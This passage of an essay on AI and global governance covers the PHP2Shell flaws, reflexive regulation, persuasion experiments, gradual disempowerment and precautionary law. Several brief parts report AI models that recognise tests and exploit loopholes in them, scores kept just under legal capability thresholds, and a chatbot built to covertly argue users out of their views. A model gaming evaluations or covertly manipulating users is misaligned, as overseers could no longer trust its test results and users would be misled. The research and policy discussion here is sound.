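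Many organisations did not know how exposed they were. Operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). (RCE, or remote code execution, means an attacker can run code on somebody else's machine.) Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, Greig reported that day in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026).

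Nobody had reported the expected wave of break-ins by 26 October. By then, one laboratory's decoy servers and sensors had recorded more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The confirmed successes were 35 break-ins on another researcher's decoys, which he had set up to be easy targets. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, withdrew a claim linking an attack on a European government agency to the flaws.

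Whittaker credits the secrecy, the difficulty of exploiting the flaws, and luck. Variety probably helped too, since an exploit that works on one server may fail on another with different settings. Having many sites on one host also had advantages. Stewart (2026), in *Your WordPress.com Site Is Protected Against PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities*, told the customers of one large host that it had already protected their sites and they didn't need to do anything. A company that runs an AI model as an online service could likewise fix it for everyone, but nobody could do this for copies of a model whose weights are public.

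PHP fixed seven more critical vulnerabilities on 19 November, one of which came from an incomplete repair of PHP2Shell, as Arghire reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026). Another flaw had been public since two days after the October release and was still unpatched that morning, according to his *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026). Four days later, he reported a further flaw that reopened the original route in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (2026). Repairs to a central component had left or exposed new problems, perhaps because so many people were now examining it.

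Accounts of the damage differ. According to the headline of *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026), the exploit "ravages servers", which conflicts with the reports from late October. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

The episode supports the argument about shared dependence better than the one about cascades. One fault exposed a large part of the web at once, after years of causing no known trouble, but it had not set off a chain of failures by 26 October. R may have been comfortably below 1, or the emergency response may have kept it there, and a single case is not enough to tell which.

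### Governance as part of the system

People who govern a complex system are also part of it, so their rules and warnings change the behaviour they are trying to control. This effect is known as reflexivity. For example, anyone could compare the old PHP code with the fixed version to see where the weakness was, so releasing the fixes also helped attackers find operators who had not installed them. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that attackers made their first attempts on 17 October, but mass activity began only shortly after the release. The leak the day before may have contributed.

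The same thing can happen with rules for AI. Suppose that a law imposes stricter duties on any model that scores above 60% on a test of hacking ability. Developers then have a reason to train models that score 59%, or to split the ability between two products that each score below the threshold. A score that was a fair guide to danger becomes a worse one once it has legal consequences. Regulators can respond by changing the test, keeping some questions secret or measuring what models do after release, and developers will adjust again.

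Warnings can also change the outcomes they predict. If a government warns of an attack and operators disconnect their servers in time, the attack fails and the warning looks exaggerated. People may then pay less attention to the next warning. It is hard to judge a regulator by results because successful prevention and a false alarm can leave the same record.

Governance can still be useful despite this complexity. Traffic lights are part of the traffic system, and drivers adapt to them, but they still prevent collisions. Reflexivity is mainly a reason to avoid rules that nobody can revise. Kolt and colleagues therefore want regulators to act early and adjust as they learn.

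### Is complexity only a metaphor?

A sceptic could accept every example so far and still object that complexity theory fits any outcome. If the PHP flaws had led to mass break-ins, people would have called it a cascade. Since they did not, people can call the web resilient. LaForge, in *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI*, recommends complexity thinking as a "useful intellectual and scientific lens", but that does not make it a source of testable predictions. Kolt and colleagues write mostly about what "could" happen. Lawmakers also cannot derive a particular policy from the claim that AI is unpredictable, since one government could use it to justify a ban and another to justify waiting.

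The best reply begins with restricted complexity, a term Kreienkamp and Pegram take from earlier writers. Real social systems are complex but not chaotic. They are partly open, they have several causes at work, and authority in them is dispersed but not absent. The people in them follow rules and pursue goals. Researchers can identify recurring patterns in such a system, even though nobody can foresee a particular event. Epidemiologists, for example, cannot name the next person to catch influenza, but they can estimate how many people each patient infects and whether an outbreak is growing.

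Applied to AI, this gives testable predictions. If shared dependence matters, operators that use the same model should fail together more often than operators that use different ones, even when both groups have the same average failure rate. If connections matter, incidents in closely linked sectors should cause more follow-on failures than similar incidents in isolated ones. Investigators who recorded the cause of each failure could estimate R directly. If failures rarely spread, and users of the same model rarely failed together, the case for treating AI as a complex system would be much weaker.

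The reply succeeds in principle, but it depends on data that hardly anyone collects. Without that data, regulators can use complexity theory to decide where to look, but not to estimate how large the risk is. A useful start would be a cross-border register of which hospitals, banks and power companies rely on which models, since in October many operators could not say whether they ran PHP.

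## Could AI weaken the institutions that are meant to govern it?

AI could weaken international institutions even if no AI system causes a disaster. Governments may settle urgent matters before an institution can meet. Companies may know things that no regulator knows, and the public may stop believing official information. In the longer run, governments may depend less on their citizens. Some of this is already visible, but much of it is a forecast, and the institutions also have problems unrelated to AI.

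### Development, displacement and destruction

New technology has always changed international law. Maas (2019), in *International Law Does Not Compute*, argues that technology does this directly, by creating new entities or making new behaviour possible, and indirectly, by shifting incentives or values. He distinguishes three effects that AI may have on the international legal order: development, displacement and destruction.

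Development means states adapt the law because AI has exposed a gap in it. Maritime law long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel, which leaves the status of a crewless cargo ship in doubt. States can solve this by changing the definition. Chesterman (2026) gives this example in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, while reviewing Maas's later book, which is largely about how to design institutions for AI. He thinks most uses of AI fit existing areas of law, unlike space travel, which opened up new territory. Development is ordinary work for lawyers and harms an institution only if it comes too late.

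Displacement happens when AI takes over some of the work of making, interpreting or enforcing the law. Suppose two states disagree about whether a factory breaches an arms treaty. At present, inspectors might visit and diplomats would argue about what they found. Instead, the states could agree to accept the output of an AI system that analyses satellite images. This would settle the dispute sooner, but the people who built the system would have decided much of what counts as a breach. A small state with good lawyers and no AI engineers would lose influence, even though the treaty had not changed.

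Destruction means that a rule no longer constrains behaviour, either because AI makes it unworkable or because powerful states no longer gain enough from obeying it. Autonomous weapons are the most likely example. The laws of war assume that a person judges whether an attack is lawful. Governments have met under a UN weapons convention since 2014 to discuss weapons that select their own targets, but they still disagree about how to define them. Chesterman observes that the states most able to deploy such weapons have tended to be the least willing to accept even non-binding commitments. So far this is a failure to make new law, and it would become destruction if armies also stopped applying existing law.

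Maas thought states could in principle deal with many of the challenges by developing the law, but that practical and political difficulties might still erode parts of it. His categories help sort outcomes, but they do not show how common each outcome is or whether AI causes it. Chesterman suspects that the legitimacy of international law is at its lowest point, but his examples of states stretching the rules include NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo and Russia's annexation of Crimea, neither of which involved AI.

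### Decisions made faster than institutions can deliberate

International institutions are slow partly by design. Delegates consult their governments, negotiate a text and then vote or seek consensus, so that states will accept the result. AI can shorten the time in which a decision is useful. Whoever can act in that time makes the decision, and the institution approves it later or not at all. If this happens often enough, governments stop bringing urgent matters to the institution, which then has less influence over less urgent ones too.

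The lag is easy to see in the EU AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021 and lawmakers adopted three years later. ChatGPT came out in between, so lawmakers had to add rules for generative AI in a hurry, but they did so and the Act is now law. Such a delay shows that an institution has trouble controlling AI, not that AI has damaged the institution.

A more direct example comes from Gaza, where the Israeli military has used an AI system called the Gospel to generate bombing targets at an unprecedented rate. Fordham International Law Journal's *AI and Dolus Specialis* quotes a source who told an Israeli magazine that "there is no time to delve deep into the target" and that superiors judged the unit by the number of targets it produced. This is one anonymous account, and commanders can hurry people without any AI. If it is accurate, though, the legal duty to examine each target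 still applied, but the unit no longer had time to carry it out.

The pressure is growing in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Most international bodies need longer than that to agree on an agenda. Some of these companies sell the models or the defences, however, so they are not neutral judges of the urgency.

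Speed weakens some institutions more than others. The director-general of the WHO can declare an emergency without a new treaty, and the asteroid network has a fixed threshold for its warnings. In both cases, states agreed in advance on who may act and when. Institutions that need states to consent to every decision are most at risk. AI is projected to push these institutions aside permanently, but this has not yet been observed.

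### Knowledge that companies have and states lack

Chesterman's main criticism of Maas's book is that it barely discusses the shift of power from governments to companies. States still make the law and control markets and the supply of chips, but companies decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. In the Global Digital Compact, adopted in 2024, UN member states commit to bringing their own digital laws into line with human rights, but they only "call on" technology companies to respect those rights.

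On 5 December 2026, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers made the discoveries in recent months while testing unreleased models, according to the companies' joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the findings did not affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is newer and meant to resist quantum computers.

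The US government learned of the weaknesses before the public did, because the companies "promptly reported" them to it and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. It also told them to remove several older encryption methods, including some that many websites use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

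Britain heard about the discovery from the United States through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) describes a briefing on 3 December by Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Whitehouse confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but would not identify the algorithms. He said questions about who had made it were "for NSA". Germany's cyber agency also advised companies and public authorities to switch quickly to quantum-safe cryptography (*BSI empfiehlt zügigen Umstieg auf quantensichere Kryptografie*, 2026), which a government could do without knowing the secret details.

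Most other states know only what the companies and agencies have published. They can still largely protect themselves, because the replacement standards are public. Whitehouse said that about 70% of UK internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. But a state without the details cannot tell which of its systems to repair first, and it has to take it on trust that there is no immediate threat. Its diplomats may also wonder whether the NSA could use the weaknesses to read their messages. There is no public evidence that the NSA has done so, but a foreign government has no way to check.

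There are good reasons for the secrecy. Publishing the method would help attackers long before every bank and ministry could change its systems, and the PHP flaws had shown in October how quickly a secret can leak once many people share it. The companies also point out that laboratories outside the United States do such research too. If a rival finds the same weaknesses, early warning to anyone is better than none. These are reasons to keep the method secret, but they do not settle which governments should be told which algorithms are weak.

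At present, the companies and one government decide that between them. States must report outbreaks to the WHO, but no similar worldwide duty covers a company that discovers a weakness in encryption everybody uses. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which Anthropic had published in July, gives details of two other cryptographic attacks that its researchers found with AI. Neither affected systems in use. Anthropic sensibly disclosed the harmless findings and withheld the dangerous ones, but no international rule required it to do so.

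Companies also choose who may use a dangerous ability. In September, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity and that it would at first limit the strongest capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The Brussels Times' *Leading AI companies identify weaknesses in internet safety* (2026) adds that both companies continued their tests despite an earlier request to stop expanding encryption research.

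All this is evidence that international institutions can become bystanders, but not that states in general are losing power. The US government gained knowledge, and its closest ally received some of it. The two companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, while Britain has kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for its highest-priority systems. A state that received none of this knowledge cannot judge which timetable fits the danger.

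### Pressure on public opinion and information

International institutions depend indirectly on public opinion, because voters choose the governments that fund the WHO, ratify treaties and decide whether to follow recommendations. If AI could change many people's minds cheaply, a state or company could use it to turn them against an institution.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how persuasive AI is, with 18,978 conversations in total. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had a non-political chat instead. The human persuaders included world debating champions and professional canvassers, and the best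 could earn cash prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

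AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants mostly could not tell which were. AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later.

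Participants in these experiments had agreed to have a political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built the chatbot, recruited registered voters from three US states, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of the voters to three groups for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

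Eight weeks of covert persuasion changed support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the open conversation changed it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9). On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was barely statistically significant and about a tenth as large as the effect of the open conversation.

The covert chatbot had few chances to argue about basic income. It raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in its group never saw it do so, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Passing mentions also had little effect, and people who had more than twice as many persuasive conversations were no more persuaded. Participants in the covert group were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend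 it, so a company that tried this might lose customers.

The two studies are compatible. AI is very persuasive once a conversation about the subject begins, but few people begin one, so its overall effect depends on reach. As a rough calculation, if an open conversation moves people by 21 points, a campaign that had one with 1 in 21 voters would move the whole electorate by 1 point on average, as much as eight weeks of covert effort. This assumes that voters respond like the participants and ignores how quickly the effect fades.

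The experiment may understate what a determined company could do. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, without training the model to persuade, and kept it restrained to avoid suspicion. On the other hand, they chose a subject on which few Americans have firm opinions and paid people to keep using the chatbot, which may have made the effect larger. A one-point shift could still decide a close election. But covert persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's answers, so auditors who regularly ask the same questions have a fair chance of detecting it.

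Neither study measured trust in an institution. Research on conspiracy theories is more relevant, since many of these theories accuse official bodies of lying. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The model could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. Telling it to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theory, and later corrections reversed the increase in belief. That instruction protects users only if the people who deploy the model want it to be accurate.

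Outside experiments, there is little evidence that AI persuasion works, though its use is better documented. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had a superhuman means of persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, and that they are not. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold conversations with the public.

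None of these experiments tested forged evidence, such as the false outbreak reports imagined earlier, which could mislead officials without persuading any voters. Confusion can also arise without forgery. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the week before the cryptography announcement, when warnings from companies and agencies seemed to conflict and even security experts struggled to judge the danger. Bitcoin's price plunged, and a US official eventually told reporters that "People don't need to hoard food".

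### States and economies that need people less

The slowest mechanism, which may also be the hardest to reverse, is AI replacing the people that institutions depend on. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose its influence over society this way without any AI system seizing power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers, officials and customers, who can strike, emigrate, refuse orders or shop elsewhere. As AI replaces people in these roles, they lose that bargaining power, even if they keep the right to vote.

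Suppose a state raises 80% of its revenue by taxing people's wages and spending. A long general strike would ruin it, so the government has to listen to the strikers. If the state instead raises 80% from a few companies that run AI systems, it can withstand the strike more easily, but it would lose most of its revenue if those companies left. Their threat to leave gives the government a reason to write the rules they want.

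AI could weaken these institutions without anyone intending it. A company that keeps human staff when AI is cheaper loses business, and a state that restricts AI may fall behind its rivals. The changes also reinforce one another, because companies that gain wealth from AI can lobby for weaker rules, which allow them to replace more people. Kulveit and colleagues describe similar pressures on culture, where AI may come to produce much of what people read and watch. Together, these changes would be a form of the accumulating harm that Kasirzadeh describes, since each step may look harmless.

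The effect on global governance would be indirect. Governments often cooperate abroad because their citizens would suffer if they did not. A government that could fight with machines would risk fewer of its own soldiers and so have less reason to settle a dispute at the UN. A treaty body could keep meeting while its member governments represented their populations less and less.

The idea that AI could make governments less responsive by replacing employees and officials is almost entirely a projection. AI already does some of their work, but that does not show that governments have become less responsive as a result. States that live on oil revenue are a possible comparison, since some political scientists think such states can ignore their citizens. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and remains a democracy, so the outcome also depends on the institutions a country has beforehand.

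The argument also depends on AI replacing people in most important roles. Voters who see this happening could tax AI companies, require human officials for certain decisions or share out ownership. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that people have to take these steps while they still have the power to insist on them. Governments could look for early signs by tracking how much of their revenue comes from human work and how many official decisions no person reviews.

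### How AI could strengthen institutions

AI may also make institutions better at their work. In 2019, the Biological Weapons Convention had a support unit of three people. A unit that small cannot read every relevant scientific paper, customs record and satellite image, but it could use AI to search them for signs that deserve a closer look. Chesterman notes that Maas surveys possible uses of AI in monitoring arms control, human rights and environmental law. Analysts already use machine learning on satellite images to find fishing vessels that do not broadcast their position. But even when AI detects a possible violation, inspectors still need permission to enter a laboratory.

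AI forecasting could help with the lack of foresight that Rhodes and Kemp found. An international body could use AI systems to estimate each week the probability that an outbreak will spread or a ceasefire will fail, then publish how accurate the forecasts were. Governments could use that record to judge the body's warnings. But the record would not make them act, since governments often ignore timely warnings because the response is expensive.

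Small delegations might gain the most from AI. A poor country may send two diplomats to a negotiation that has five meetings at once, while a rich one sends thirty. AI can translate drafts overnight, compare a clause with existing treaties and suggest amendments. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly suggest that cheap, skilled persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals in campaigns. AI persuasion could also help a health agency answer rumours, since AI can lower belief in conspiracy theories as well as raise it.

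Even the cryptography case partly supports this view. The two companies looked for weaknesses before releasing their models, which gave defenders time to prepare. Without AI, the flaws might have stayed hidden for years, or a hostile state might have found them first and told nobody.

These benefits depend on who controls the tools. A delegation that drafts its position with a foreign company's model may reveal its strategy to that company, and perhaps to its government. If most delegations use the same model, they may all overlook the same flaw in a treaty. Institutions could reduce both risks by running models on their own computers and checking important work with a second, independent model, but the smallest delegations would need help paying for this.

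## When should the law act if the evidence is incomplete?

Much of the evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe or weaken institutions is still projection. Better evidence will come, but some of it will come from harm that has already happened. Lawmakers have to choose between acting on weak evidence and waiting for stronger evidence that may arrive too late.

### The timing problem

The British scholar David Collingridge described this choice in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote of new technology that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025). By the time the harm is clear, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, so it is hard to change.

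A law can become harder to pass while legislators wait for evidence, as happened with car exhaust. Scientists traced the smog in Los Angeles to exhaust fumes only in the 1950s. A legislator who proposed exhaust limits in 1910 would have had no evidence for them, while one who proposed them in 1955 had the evidence but also had to persuade millions of drivers and a powerful industry. Bengio and colleagues call the AI version of this problem an "evidence dilemma". They add that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work.

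Collingridge did not consider the problem insurmountable, and experience largely supports him. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article from the 2010s, reviews some 40 years of government efforts to manage dangerous technologies. Collingridge thought nuclear power showed his dilemma most clearly, but it became one of the successes. Regulators could not calculate every way a reactor might fail, but they could require several layers of safety at a small number of plants with competent operators, and hardly anyone opposed strict control in principle. The Chernobyl disaster caused about 35 early deaths and some 4,000 projected deaths from cancer, fewer than the estimated 13,200 deaths caused by pollution from American coal plants in 2010 alone. The article acknowledges that a few decades may be too short to judge systems that fail very rarely.

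Governments have struggled more with risks that depend on how people use a technology, and with technologies that are hard to define, which the article says include AI. As with nuclear power, regulators have the advantage that only a few companies train frontier AI models, but there is no similar agreement that these models need strict control. Everyday use of AI is more like smartphone use, which inspectors cannot supervise. Regulators can no longer act early on products already in wide use, but each new generation of models gives them another chance to act before release.

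If a legislature waits to regulate AI, judges will make the first decisions under existing law, usually after the harm has occurred. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes the prosecution of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program disabled thousands of computers in 1988. The internet had hardly any formal governance then, so the courts had to decide what was acceptable under existing criminal law.

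### Weak and strong precaution

Under the precautionary principle, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. The principle has stronger and weaker versions. The Rio Declaration, which states adopted at a UN conference in 1992, contains a weak one. As quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, it refers only to "cost-effective measures". Governments can't use uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing under this version, but it doesn't require them to act or specify how much to spend.

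Strong versions of the precautionary principle create an obligation to take precautions. In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. They declared that people should take precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and that whoever proposes the activity should bear the burden of proof. Most countries already regulate medicines this way, requiring a company to show a regulator that a drug is safe before selling it.

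Critics of precaution often cite a rival "innovation principle", which asks lawmakers to consider how a rule will affect innovation. Kaivanto (2025) argues in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* that the weak forms of the two principles are compatible, because both consider the benefits lost by wrongly blocking a useful technology. If so, most of the real disagreement is about strong precaution.

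In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2006) argues that when a catastrophe is possible, it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a disaster that is unlikely but enormous. Politicians also put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. The principle also depends on a distinction between risk, where people can assign probabilities to the outcomes, and uncertainty, where they cannot.

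AI may well be a case of uncertainty. The experts in the Delphi study did give probabilities, but these were averages of opinion. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, wonders on what basis anyone could say whether the chance of horrific harm from AI in the next 50 years is 10% or 60%. (Frank Knight was the economist who drew the distinction in 1921.)

One rule for choosing when the probabilities are unknown is maximin, which means picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with two options. With the first, you either receive $100 or get shot. With the second, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second is better. Gardiner, who builds on John Rawls's theory of justice, recommends the rule only if the threat is credible, the worst outcome is unacceptable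 and the choosers care little about the gains they might miss by choosing the safer option.

AI as a whole does not meet that last condition because, as Sunstein points out, eliminating its worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. But a particular measure may meet it. Testing a new model for three months before release would lose three months of benefits, while banning it would lose all of them, so maximin could support the test without supporting the ban. Sunstein therefore advises regulators to ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by avoiding it.

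A rough estimate of a rule's benefits is sometimes enough to justify it. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, Sunstein would adopt it without knowing how likely each outcome is, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. This method, called breakeven analysis, doesn't help when the possible benefits range from nothing to the survival of humanity.

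### What does delay cost?

Kolt and colleagues propose three principles for governing AI when the evidence is incomplete: regulators should be able to act early and on a large scale, rules should adapt to new information, and officials should require less evidence before they intervene.

Kolt and colleagues compare early action to closing borders in a pandemic, which works best before the virus has spread, when people know least about it. The case for a drastic measure can therefore weaken as the evidence improves. Scale also matters because a fault in a popular stock-trading tool, for example, may affect thousands of firms at once, far more than human inspectors can check. Kolt and colleagues think automated oversight may be necessary in such cases, despite its own risks. Regulators might also tighten a safety standard after interim results from red-teaming, in which testers try to make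 a model do something dangerous, rather than wait for the final results.

The central argument for acting early is that when harm spreads through connected systems, the damage from delay multiplies, while the burden of early precautions often just adds up month by month. Delay can then do many times more harm than acting early.

"AI and the Failure of Global Governance" gives no figures, but an invented case can show when its argument works. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a widely used AI system has a fault that lets criminals steal money, and investigators need six months to find out whether it does. Meanwhile, the regulator can disconnect the system from payment networks, which costs $5 million a month and stops any further harm. If the fault is real, it has already done $10 million of harm.

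If the harm starts at $10 million and doubles every month, it reaches $640 million after six months. Waiting adds $630 million, or an expected $63 million given the 10% probability. Six months of precaution cost $30 million, so the regulator should act. If the harm instead grows by $10 million a month, waiting adds $60 million, or an expected $6 million, and the regulator should wait.

The length of the investigation matters too:

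| Length of investigation | Cost of precaution | Expected harm added if harm doubles monthly | Expected harm added if harm grows by $10m a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $15m | $7m | $3m |
| 4 months | $20m | $15m | $4m |
| 5 months | $25m | $31m | $5m |
| 6 months | $30m | $63m | $6m |
| 12 months | $60m | $4,095m | $12m |

If harm grows steadily, waiting is better than taking the precaution however long the investigation takes, unless the probability that the fault is real exceeds 50%. If harm doubles every month, waiting is better for up to four months and then quickly becomes ruinous. For a twelve-month investigation, a probability of only 0.15% would justify the precaution. This supports Kolt and colleagues' view that regulators should worry less about exact probabilities when harm compounds.

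In both patterns, the harm grows from $10 million to $20 million in the first month. After two months it is $40 million if it is doubling and $30 million if it isn't, a difference that late or incomplete reports could easily hide. A regulator who can't tell which pattern applies should take the six-month precaution if the chance of doubling, assuming the fault is real, is above about 42%.

Smaller changes to the assumptions also reverse the answer. If the harm doubles every two months instead of every month, waiting six months adds only $7 million in expectation. Doubling also has to stop eventually, and if the harm levels off at $200 million because the criminals have run out of victims, waiting adds $19 million, which is less than the cost of precaution.

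The cost of precaution can also multiply. A medical AI system that reaches twice as many patients each month does twice as much good. If the $5 million monthly cost of holding it back also doubled each month, six months of precaution would cost $315 million, five times the expected harm from waiting. Kolt and colleagues say only that the costs of early intervention are "often" additive. This reasonably describes extra safeguards on a product already in use, but it is a less accurate description of a long ban on a technology that is spreading fast.

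Whether harm compounds depends largely on whether R, the average number of further failures each failure causes, is above 1. Nobody has measured R for AI, so the argument for early action is strongest where systems are closely connected and hard to disconnect, such as payments and electricity. The argument is much weaker for a chatbot whose mistakes affect only one user.

### Objections to acting early

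Precaution can block research that would reduce the risk. If a law forbids companies to train a certain kind of model, nobody can study how such a model fails. A law could partly avoid this problem by allowing dangerous models inside secure laboratories but not in public products. Biologists took a similar approach to recombinant DNA in the 1970s. They paused experiments that combined genes from different organisms while experts assessed the danger, then resumed them under tighter laboratory rules. No catastrophe followed, but *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that we cannot tell from the good outcome whether the biologists judged the danger correctly or were lucky. Governments could also control much of that research through public funding, whereas companies pay for most frontier AI themselves.

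Precautions can also create risks. Nuclear power and genetically modified crops were once standard examples of technologies that called for maximin, but Sunstein thinks those examples now look badly out of date. If fear of reactors kept coal plants open, it probably caused deaths. The equivalent mistake with AI would be to delay a system that diagnoses disease better than the available doctors. A regulator can reduce this danger by comparing the risks of the precaution with those of the technology, but competitors and others who gain from a delay will have an interest in the result.

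Others complain that the principle is too vague to guide anyone. Sunstein concedes that his own version does not settle how likely or how terrible a catastrophe must be, or how much to spend on preventing it. He describes the end of his 2024 essay as a "mildly desperate" request for help from decision theorists. Sachs (2011), another legal scholar, uses American chemicals law to defend even the strong principle against this charge. The general principle can be vague as long as each law that applies it is precise. The asteroid network's 1% threshold is that precise, but it relies on odds that nobody can calculate for AI.

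False alarms are a more practical problem because they use up political support. In the invented case, a regulator who acts on a 10% chance will be wrong nine times out of ten. The policy is still sound if the harm doubles monthly, because over ten such cases the precautions cost $300 million and prevent $630 million of harm on average. But there is a 35% chance that none of the ten faults is real. The regulator would then have spent $300 million without preventing any harm, and might not have the support to act on an eleventh case.

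Governments can probably make public patience with false alarms last longer if they say in advance that most alarms will be false, start with precautions that cause little disruption, and end each precaution automatically once investigators clear the system. These steps would not help much if a single precaution, such as shutting down a payment network, angered millions of people on the first day.

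### Legal tools for acting under uncertainty

A compute threshold, like the one in the EU AI Act, places stricter duties on models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A company and its regulator can both tell before training starts whether a model will cross the threshold. But computing power is only an indirect measure of danger. If developers halve the computing power needed for a given ability each year, then after three years they can build an equally able model with an eighth of the computing power and escape the rule. Bengio and colleagues also report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, which a measure of training compute may miss.

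A capability threshold tracks the danger more closely than a computing-power threshold, but it depends on tests. These tests have become less reliable because models more often distinguish them from real use and exploit loopholes in them. Developers may also aim to score just below the threshold. The two thresholds work better together, with computing power determining who must run the tests and the results determining what happens next. Either will go out of date if it stays fixed. Laws against cloning and stem-cell research defined their scope so poorly that scientists easily got round them.

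Sunset clauses make a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it, while review clauses require the legislature to reconsider the law but leave it in force. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American group that favours light regulation, recommends sunset clauses and mandatory reviews for AI rules. It also argues for restraint while information is scarce, because waiting preserves the option to regulate better later. A sunset clause protects against a mistaken rule that nobody bothers to repeal, and it makes an early rule easier to accept. But the rule expires whether or not the danger has passed, and a company that dislikes it only has to block its renewal. A review clause avoids both problems, although the legislature can hold the review and change nothing.

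Delegated rule-making lets an agency change the details of a law while the legislature sets its aims, which is much faster than passing a new law. The text of the EU AI Act is hard to amend, but the European Commission can change certain key provisions through delegated acts, and technical standards and a code of practice supply other details. American executive orders are faster still, but the next president can revoke them just as quickly. President Biden issued one on AI in October 2023, with binding reporting requirements, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

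Kolt and colleagues observe that the main frameworks do not specify what information should lead to a change. For instance, it is unclear what the EU would need to learn before adding a use of AI to its list of high-risk systems. They regard this flexibility as an advantage on balance, since nobody can foresee every contingency. But it also means an agency under pressure can always say it needs more evidence. A law could leave the agency free to choose its response but require it to make a public decision within, say, 60 days of a failed safety test.

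Incident reporting supplies some of the missing evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement of points on which AI researchers from around the world agree, says that reports from frontier developers would greatly help research into the risks. But a duty to report fails if the law defines incidents badly. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* criticises the Act for defining a "serious incident" only for AI systems (the finished products) and not for the general-purpose models inside them. A developer whose model behaves dangerously in the laboratory could therefore argue that it has nothing to report. Reports of actual harm also arrive too late to prevent a sudden catastrophe, and when many operators use the same model, there may be no incidents until all their systems fail at once.

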